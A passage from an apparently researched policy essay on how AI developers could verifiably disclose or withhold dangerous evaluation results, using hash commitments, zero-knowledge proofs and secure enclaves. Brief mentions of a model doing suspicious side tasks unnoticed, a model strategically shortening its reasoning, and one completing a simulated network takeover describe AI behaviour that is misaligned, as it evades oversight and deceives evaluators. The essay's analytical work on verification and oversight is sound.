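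Reviewers who suspect wrongdoing have less protection than employees. California legislators dropped contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, so a reviewer who broke a confidentiality agreement to expose an improper redaction might have no defence under that law. The right to disclose that a finding depends on redacted material partly makes up for this, because reviewers can warn readers without breaking the agreement. A right to say publicly whether they think each redaction was justified would go further, and would restore what METR could do in March.

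Legislators could read the evidence themselves, and unlike METR, they don't need Anthropic to invite them back. Mowshowitz accepts the November redactions as necessary to get any report, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. On 27 November a UK parliamentary committee requested the unredacted report. A request is easier to refuse than a subpoena, and politicians would need experts to interpret what they received.

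## Can cryptography show that a rule was followed?

When an outside reviewer vouches for material the public can't see, the public still has to trust the reviewer. Cryptography can replace part of that trust with a calculation that anyone can repeat. A developer can use it to commit to a text in advance, or to show that a particular model gave a particular answer, without publishing the text or the model.

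### Fixing a hidden result in advance

Suppose a developer decides not to release any model that scores above 40% on a test of weapons knowledge, and its new model scores 37%. The developer considers both numbers too sensitive to publish this year. It writes "threshold 40%, score 37%", adds a long random string, and runs the text through a hash function, a standard program that turns any text into a short fingerprint. It publishes only the fingerprint, which is called a hash commitment. A year later it publishes the text and the random string, and anyone can run the same program and check whether the fingerprints match. Changing the 37 to 36 would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint under a modern hash function.

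The random string prevents guessing. Two whole percentages from 0 to 100 can form only 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs. Without the string, a laptop could compute the fingerprint of every pair in less than a second and find the one that matched. A random string of 128 bits multiplies the possibilities by about 3.4 × 10^38, which makes that search infeasible.

The commitment proves that the text hasn't changed since the developer published the fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the text is true, because a developer can commit to a false score. But it ties the developer to one version, which a leaked file or an employee's testimony could later contradict.

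Because the example puts both numbers in one text, the developer could have seen the 37% score before choosing the 40% threshold. To show that the threshold came first, the developer would have to publish a fingerprint of the threshold before the test and a separate fingerprint of the score afterwards.

### Fingerprints for unfixed software flaws

Anthropic already publishes commitments for the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview and its other models find in other people's software. On 2 November 2026 its ledger had 7,349 entries, each with a fingerprint of one finding's details. Until the company reports a flaw, readers see only the fingerprint and a date. After the report, they can also see how severe the flaw is. When the disclosure period ends, they can see which project it affects and check the details against the fingerprint.

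This makes it harder for a company to claim thousands of secret findings and write some of them up later. But the dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the fingerprints, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the fingerprint. A sceptical reader can rely only on the date when somebody outside the company first saved a copy.

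The ledger also leaves out most of the 37,966 candidate findings the models had produced by the same date. Anthropic lists only those it has reported or plans to report. Many of the others may be false alarms or duplicates, but readers can't check that from the fingerprints.

### Opening only the flattering result

A developer could commit to ten test results and later reveal only the best one. That result would match its fingerprint but still mislead readers. If every score between 0 and 1 were equally likely, the best of ten would average 0.91, while a typical result would average 0.5.

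Companies do choose among results in this way, with or without commitments. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. Even if all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would have put the top score about two standard deviations above the average.

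A numbered public log limits this trick. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who has saved the latest entry can tell if the developer alters or deletes an earlier one. The developer must also promise to open every entry by a fixed date. If it then opens only entry 7 of 10, readers can see that nine results are missing and assume the worst about them. Anthropic's ledger has part of this design. A withdrawn entry keeps its fingerprint and date, and is marked in the status column. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments to benchmark scores on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of, so that no single company could rewrite it.

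The log can't reveal a test that a developer never entered. A developer could run a test ten times in private and log only the best run. Cheating would be harder if the developer had to commit to the model, the questions and the number of attempts in a log entry before each test.

Some entries will always be too dangerous to open in full. A developer can make a separate fingerprint for each part of an entry. It could then open the threshold and the score on time and leave the questions closed.

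The same method would work for redacted risk reports. A developer could publish a fingerprint for every paragraph of the full text, in order, and then release the paragraphs it considers safe. Readers would see where paragraphs were missing, and if the developer released a hidden paragraph later, they could tell whether it had been changed. Employees entitled to the full report could check their copy against the fingerprints. At present, readers depend on a reviewer such as METR to confirm that a company has marked every cut.

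### Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

The public learns nothing from a commitment until the developer opens it, but with a zero-knowledge proof the developer can immediately convince people that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced, but he hasn't learned which ball is red. In proofs about computer calculations, a hash function usually generates the random choices that the friend makes here, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

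With this method, a developer could commit to a threshold and a score, then prove that the score was below the threshold without revealing either. That would suit a fixed-threshold rule well, provided the committed score was real.

Google has used a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about an attack it kept secret. In March 2026, its quantum researchers estimated that early quantum computers could break a key in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies, in as little as nine minutes. They withheld the circuits, which are the sequences of operations the computer would carry out. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* describes the proof as a way for others to verify the claims without learning sensitive details.

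According to Symbolic Software (2026), the proof shows that Google has a circuit of the claimed size that performs one central step of the attack correctly on 9,024 pseudo-random inputs. This is good evidence that the circuit works, because a circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing. But the nine-minute estimate also depends on how fast a future quantum computer will run, which the proof doesn't cover.

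Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a "proof" of a much better circuit. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited bugs in Google's software and had made no quantum breakthrough. Google fixed the bugs, and Google's scientific claims still stand. Even when the mathematics of a proof is sound, the program that implements it can accept a false claim.

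Other people reproduced and improved Google's secret circuits within two months, according to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Google's announcement may have helped them, because they then knew that a circuit of that size existed and was worth looking for. A developer that proved its model had a dangerous ability could encourage rivals and attackers in the same way.

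### Proving which model gave an answer

A basic worry about AI tests is that the model a company tested isn't the one it sells. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype meant to rule this out. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each reply showing that those weights produced it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that an evaluator could use the proofs to confirm that customers get the model it tested, and that a regulator could check that a company's chips were running only approved models.

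Anthropic and its academic partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters (learned numbers), about 17 billion of which it uses for each token (piece of a word). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one high-end H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Anyone can check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally, which is a heavy load for every customer's request but manageable for a test. At this speed, one chip would take about 2.6 hours to prove 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin.

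FlashProve suits some tests much better than others. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, points out that by default a FlashProve proof covers only the model's single most likely next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. That is enough for a multiple-choice question with a single-letter answer, but not for a hacking test in which the model works for hours. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply, but against a looser standard.

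These proofs also require exact whole-number arithmetic, so they apply to a rounded version of the model. The most likely token differed between FlashProve's rounded version and the ordinary one at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A proven score is therefore for a slightly different version of the model that customers use. The software is also a risk. Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is secure, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

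Solberg's own system proves a whole reply, including any random choices the model made and the point at which it stopped. It handles models of 32 billion parameters. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a company's secret weights. Solberg therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are public.

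*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that checks random samples of the calculation the provider actually ran, rather than a rounded stand-in, but gives a weaker guarantee. Under the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computing, or replace almost half of the words, and still pass. Stricter settings require more computing, and the full proofs so far are for small models of up to 4 billion parameters.

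### Hiding the questions as well

FlashProve hides the weights from the evaluator, but the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them, so the questions could leak into training data. Secure hardware can hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer.

The chip creates an enclave, a sealed area whose memory it encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of all the software in the enclave with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The developer and the evaluator each check this fingerprint against the program they agreed on. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions only after both checks succeed. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

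Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google and several testing organisations, did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's commercial models. They tested it on private safety questions from the industry group MLCommons and on a secret set from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in Singapore. They report that the method added less than 5% to the computing required. A 2024 trial of the same approach, with Anthropic and the British institute, handled only GPT-2 and five rows of data.

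Their system also lets either side redact part of its program. The enclave ensures that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The other side can therefore be confident, without reading the hidden code, that it won't leak their secrets. A machine can enforce this withholding rule because it can check which functions the code uses.

The hardware approach takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because it relies on trust in a company. The chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider could break the protection if they colluded. In the Gemini test, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators depended mainly on the chip makers for independence from Google.

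*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public log, where the enclave publishes each score with fingerprints of the model and the test. Customers can later check that they are using the same model. If a regulator required every official test to run this way, a company could no longer drop its bad official results, though it could still run the tests privately first. The prototype used a compressed version of a model with 8 billion parameters. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, mostly because it ran on slower general-purpose processors.

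| System | Largest model | Extra cost | What it hides | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times the chip time | Weights | The proof software |
| Solberg's Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the running time | Nothing reliably | The proof software |
| Enclave test by Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not public | Under 5% | Weights and questions | Chip makers and cloud provider not to collude |
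| Enclave test by Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the price | Weights and questions | The hardware vendor |

### Was it the right test?

All these systems can certify a score that is worthless because the experiment was flawed. When Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was good at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems, but only because METR asked. A cryptographic proof would have confirmed that the model produced those results, but it would not have revealed the problems.

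A proof also can't show that the model or its testers tried to get the best performance. It would have certified the scores from Anthropic's early tests that left out basic techniques for doing so. Song says FlashProve-Next doesn't protect against a model that strategically shortens its own reasoning. A developer could commit in advance to an amount of training and a number of attempts, and a log could show that it had kept to them. But somebody who understands the model would still have to judge whether that was enough.

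Cryptography is least able to verify balancing tests. A program can compare two numbers, but it can't determine whether the public's interest in a paragraph outweighs the company's interest in withholding it. Anthropic could prove that a redacted passage hadn't changed since February, but readers would still have to trust someone's judgment that removing it was right.

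## Can publishing the criteria do harm?

Publishing a withholding rule can do harm as well as good. Attackers and rivals can read it, and the public may trust it more than it should. Some of the harm comes from the rule itself and some from the notices a company issues when it applies the rule. A company can avoid the harm from notices by publishing the rule without issuing them.

### Does a threshold help attackers?

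A criterion for withholding dangerous results also describes what its author considers dangerous. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "idea hazard" for cases where the mere idea of a harmful use might prompt somebody to try it. Something like this has happened with biological and chemical weapons. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague in 1999 that they had become aware of such weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them", according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. In an older example from *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in Geneva, and Japan inferred from this that the weapons were useful and developed its own.

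A notice that a company has withheld a result can reveal more than the rule for withholding it, because the notice suggests that somebody found something. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recall a saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that one could be built. Attackers also learn from a notice which model to target. A few people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

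The objection is weaker against publishing the rule itself, at least where the danger is well known. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the biological thresholds of six developers and finds that they are slight variations on one test: whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. An attacker would learn almost nothing if a seventh developer published a similar threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise concludes that developers can publish general details of a risk without undermining security, especially if other models have already demonstrated it.

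Prior publication is a poor reason to repeat technical details, though. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that each new mention of a published hazard makes it a little easier to find. Lewis and colleagues add that the harm depends on who the attackers are, because a few skilled ones would probably discover an easy fact themselves, but many unskilled ones never would. A criterion that names the hardest step in making a weapon is therefore much riskier than one that names only the general danger.

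Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. When other laboratories received samples, their tests contradicted the finding about antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues think the secrecy limited how many groups could work on a remedy. They also warn that a public argument over whether to suppress a finding shows attackers which approaches experts fear most. A company is less likely to have that argument if it sets its rules for withholding results before it has the result.

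### What rivals can infer

Models with dangerous capabilities tend to be good at other things too, so rivals can infer roughly how strong a model is from a notice that it has crossed a threshold. Shevlane and colleagues worry that a developer may cut safety work to catch up if it learns it is behind, or rush out a product if it hears that a competitor's is coming. Ding's model of safety warnings predicts a similar race. Developers already disclose this kind of information. OpenAI, for example, says that in June 2025 it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold in biology.

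Evidence that such a notice has made a rival less careful is hard to find, partly because a company that skipped safety tests to catch up would probably not admit it. A notice also reveals less when rivals are already close. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both "substantially exceeded" its estimate of how fast cyber capabilities were growing. This suggests OpenAI was not far behind, regardless of what it learned from Anthropic's announcement.

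Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers report to one another only when a model crosses a high threshold, and share more once they deploy it. They also suggest reporting alignment problems promptly, because these reveal less about how capable a model is. But a company that waits for deployment might never share the details of a model it keeps for internal use.

### Gaming a known rule

A developer that knows the threshold can aim for a result just below it. Suppose a rule forbids releasing a model that scores above 40% on a weapons test, and a model's true average is 42%. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single run has about a 25% chance of scoring below 40%. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score has about a 77% chance of passing.

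Developers can also choose their words carefully. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, when its private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times.

Keeping the rule secret wouldn't stop a developer from aiming for results just below the threshold, because a developer that writes its own rule always knows where the threshold is. Publication gives it more reason to stay below, since outsiders will react if it admits to crossing the threshold. But publication also lets outsiders notice when result after result falls just short.

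The objection is stronger when a government or an outside auditor runs the test. Shevlane and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company designed diesel cars to pass official emissions tests while polluting more on the road. They propose keeping some test questions private, which is possible even if the threshold is public. Public questions also lose their value quickly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the publicly described biology benchmarks in recent model reports had all rapidly saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

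Keeping test questions private solves only part of the problem. Even when the questions are private, developers who keep discarding models that fail safety tests may gradually select training methods that produce models that only look safe.

### "Too dangerous to release" as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence on its own. Marcus gives better reasons for suspicion in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noting that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement and that the model was on general sale two months later. The warning was still good publicity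 at that point, as Nolan (2026) reminded readers in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had initially deemed the model too dangerous to release.

Anthropic's best defence is that outsiders confirmed the danger. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so it is unclear how the model would do against a well-defended company.

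These tests show that Anthropic didn't invent the danger, but a true warning can still be good marketing. Outsiders could judge the company's motive better if it had published its criterion for withholding the model beforehand, because a developer that follows a rule it announced a year earlier has less freedom to time the decision to suit its investors. Anthropic had published no such rule and no clear standard for lifting the restriction, so it had little evidence to offer when critics questioned its motives. The charge of advertising is therefore a reason to publish criteria for both withholding a model and lifting the restriction.

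Some of the people who told Mills about dangerous unreleased models wanted the companies to stop training new models, so their warnings don't look like marketing.

### Reassurance from a vague rule

People may relax when they hear that a company has a rule, even if the rule would permit almost anything. The Frontier Model Forum points out that all six biological thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and that these words are ambiguous enough to leave the decision to each developer's judgement. Two companies could get the same test result and disagree about whether it meets the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 revision, calls the High threshold for cyberattacks "pretty vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need from its safeguards against misuse.

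Readers may also be unable to see how a company applies the rule. Epoch AI says the methods and results of many biological tests are very opaque. It accepts that developers may want to avoid spreading dangerous information but doubts that this fully explains the opacity.

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway, quoted in *The Transparency Tax* (Woods 2018), argued that countries can benefit from human rights treaties they don't honour if others reward them for signing. Something similar may have happened in 2017, when the White House's charter on software flaws took some pressure off the campaign for a law.

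A secret rule would be worse, because nobody could criticise its wording. But a company deserves little credit for a rule until people see evidence of how the company applies it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, and recommends a concrete plan for analysing disclosed information and acting on it.

### Delay, separate versions and internal checks

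Woods, a law professor, distinguishes openness about what a rule requires from openness about the reasons for it, who is behind it and who knows about it. Woods concludes that the first kind usually does the least harm. The harm Woods had in mind was different, the loss of an ambiguity that lets people with different motives support the same law, but the conclusion still fits withholding rules fairly well because a general criterion reveals less than the reasons for hiding a particular passage. Woods also discusses three remedies for information that is riskier to publish.

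The first is delay, which Woods calls a "sunrise provision". It best addresses the worry about rivals, because a company's lead loses value with time. It also helps against attackers if somebody can fix the weakness in the meantime. The drawback is that the public learns too late to influence the decision. The Frontier Model Forum gives 12 months as an example of a delay before sharing a model's weaknesses. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate they would grow almost sixfold in 12 months, so the public would be reading about models far behind the current ones.

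If a company delays publishing its rule, it loses most of the benefit, because nobody can hold it to a rule they haven't seen. If part of the rule is too sensitive to publish right away, the company could publish a hash commitment to the text immediately and release the text later.

Separate versions for different readers can keep details from attackers and rivals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive information that isn't central to the results, and giving high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security. The public then has to rely on those evaluators, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the evaluators from correcting a misleading public version.

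Lawyers call this "acoustic separation", and Woods gives an extreme example from Jeremy Bentham. A state that wants to deter crime but dislikes killing could lie by announcing that it hangs criminals, then secretly letting them go into hiding. The political theorist Dennis Thompson would allow separate messages only if they improve the policy, citizens have a chance to evaluate it, and officials justify it publicly. A developer's public version should therefore be a less detailed account of the same facts that doesn't lead readers to a conclusion the full version would contradict.

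Internal checks, such as an inspector general or a board that reads the secret material, are the best remedy for gaming and false reassurance. They can catch a company choosing a convenient test or always interpreting a vague word in its own favour. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review, is one such check. But the public gets the checker's opinion rather than evidence, and Woods warns that a weak check could "induce trust where it is not warranted". A checker that never publishes its disagreements with the company would do little to reassure a careful reader.

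### One criterion at three levels of detail

How much harm a criterion does depends heavily on how much detail it contains. Suppose a developer is deciding how to word its rule for withholding the results of biological tests. It could choose among three versions:

1. **General:** "We withhold results that could seriously help someone cause biological harm."
2. **Intermediate:** "We withhold the details of a result if the model gives people with basic scientific training significantly more help in making a known biological weapon than they could get online in 2023. We still publish the overall finding."
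3. **Detailed:** The intermediate version, plus a list of the laboratory tasks in the test, the score that counts as significant on each, and the stages at which beginners most often fail.

| Version | What a citizen gains | What a rival gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | The subject of the secrecy, but no way to identify a breach | Nothing | Nothing new |
| Intermediate | A comparison to ask about, and a promised finding to look for | Very little, since other developers publish similar criteria | A concern that is already public |
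| Detailed | Exact pass marks, though few people could interpret them | The company's test design and, after a notice, a good estimate of its model's ability | A guide to the hardest stages and where a model might help |

Publishing the intermediate version instead of the general one helps citizens a lot and attackers hardly at all. The fixed year, for example, is useful because if the developer compared each model with whatever was available at the time, every new model might seem to add only a little danger, even as the total grew. Publishing the detailed version instead of the intermediate one mostly helps rivals and attackers. The detailed version may also leave gaps, since hazardous work can easily fall outside a list of agents and experiments, as Lewis and colleagues note.

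The intermediate version's weak point is the word "significantly". The developer could define it without naming any tasks, by calling help significant if beginners with the model complete at least twice as many tasks as beginners with only the internet. If the two groups completed 18 and 10 tasks, the ratio would be 1.8, just below the threshold. To make gaming harder, the developer could promise to publish the ratio's uncertainty range as well. A range of 1.4 to 2.3 would show that the model might already have crossed the threshold. If the exact figures would help rivals, the developer could withhold them until it released the model, or until a fixed date if it kept the model for internal use.
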